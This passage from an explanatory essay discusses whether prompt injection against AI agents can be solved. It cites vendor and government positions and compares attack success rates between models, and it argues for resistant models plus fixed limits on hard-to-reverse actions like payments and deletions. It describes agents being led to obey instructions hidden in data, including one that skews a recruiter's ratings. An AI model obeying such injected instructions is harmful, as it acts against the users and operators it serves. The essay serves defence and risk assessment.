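New models come out faster than independent tests of them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks after Astra's, so even the September figures are for a model that already has a successor.

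### Whether anyone can solve it

OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre say that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. Gavish, at Google, similarly writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. OpenAI and Google take this position even though their own results keep improving.

Attacks succeed less often in tests, but this is compatible with the pessimistic view that nothing inside a language model guarantees that an instruction in data will have no effect. A lower success rate can't establish such a guarantee.

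Attack success rates still matter a lot in practice. If an agent faced a million attacks like those in OpenAI's test, it would follow about 37,700 of them at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate and about 2,100 at Astra's. Most people would call that major progress, but even the lower rate is a poor basis for giving an agent unsupervised access to a company's bank account, because an attacker can choose the target and keep trying, and needs to succeed only once.

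The case for pessimism would be weaker if a model design separated instructions from data by construction, so that protection didn't depend on what training happened to cover. It would also be weaker if a model withstood long, well-funded attacks by people who knew exactly how its defences worked. Nasr and colleagues would accept a defence that relies on the amount of computation needed to break it, as much of cryptography does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day doesn't meet that standard.

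Until then, operators need both a resistant model, to reduce the number of successful injections, and fixed limits, to reduce what each one can do. The limits matter most for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions. Neither CaMeL nor a confirmation button does much to help the recruiter, whose risk is an undeserved rating. The recruiter's best protection may be to look at the portfolio before deciding whom to interview.
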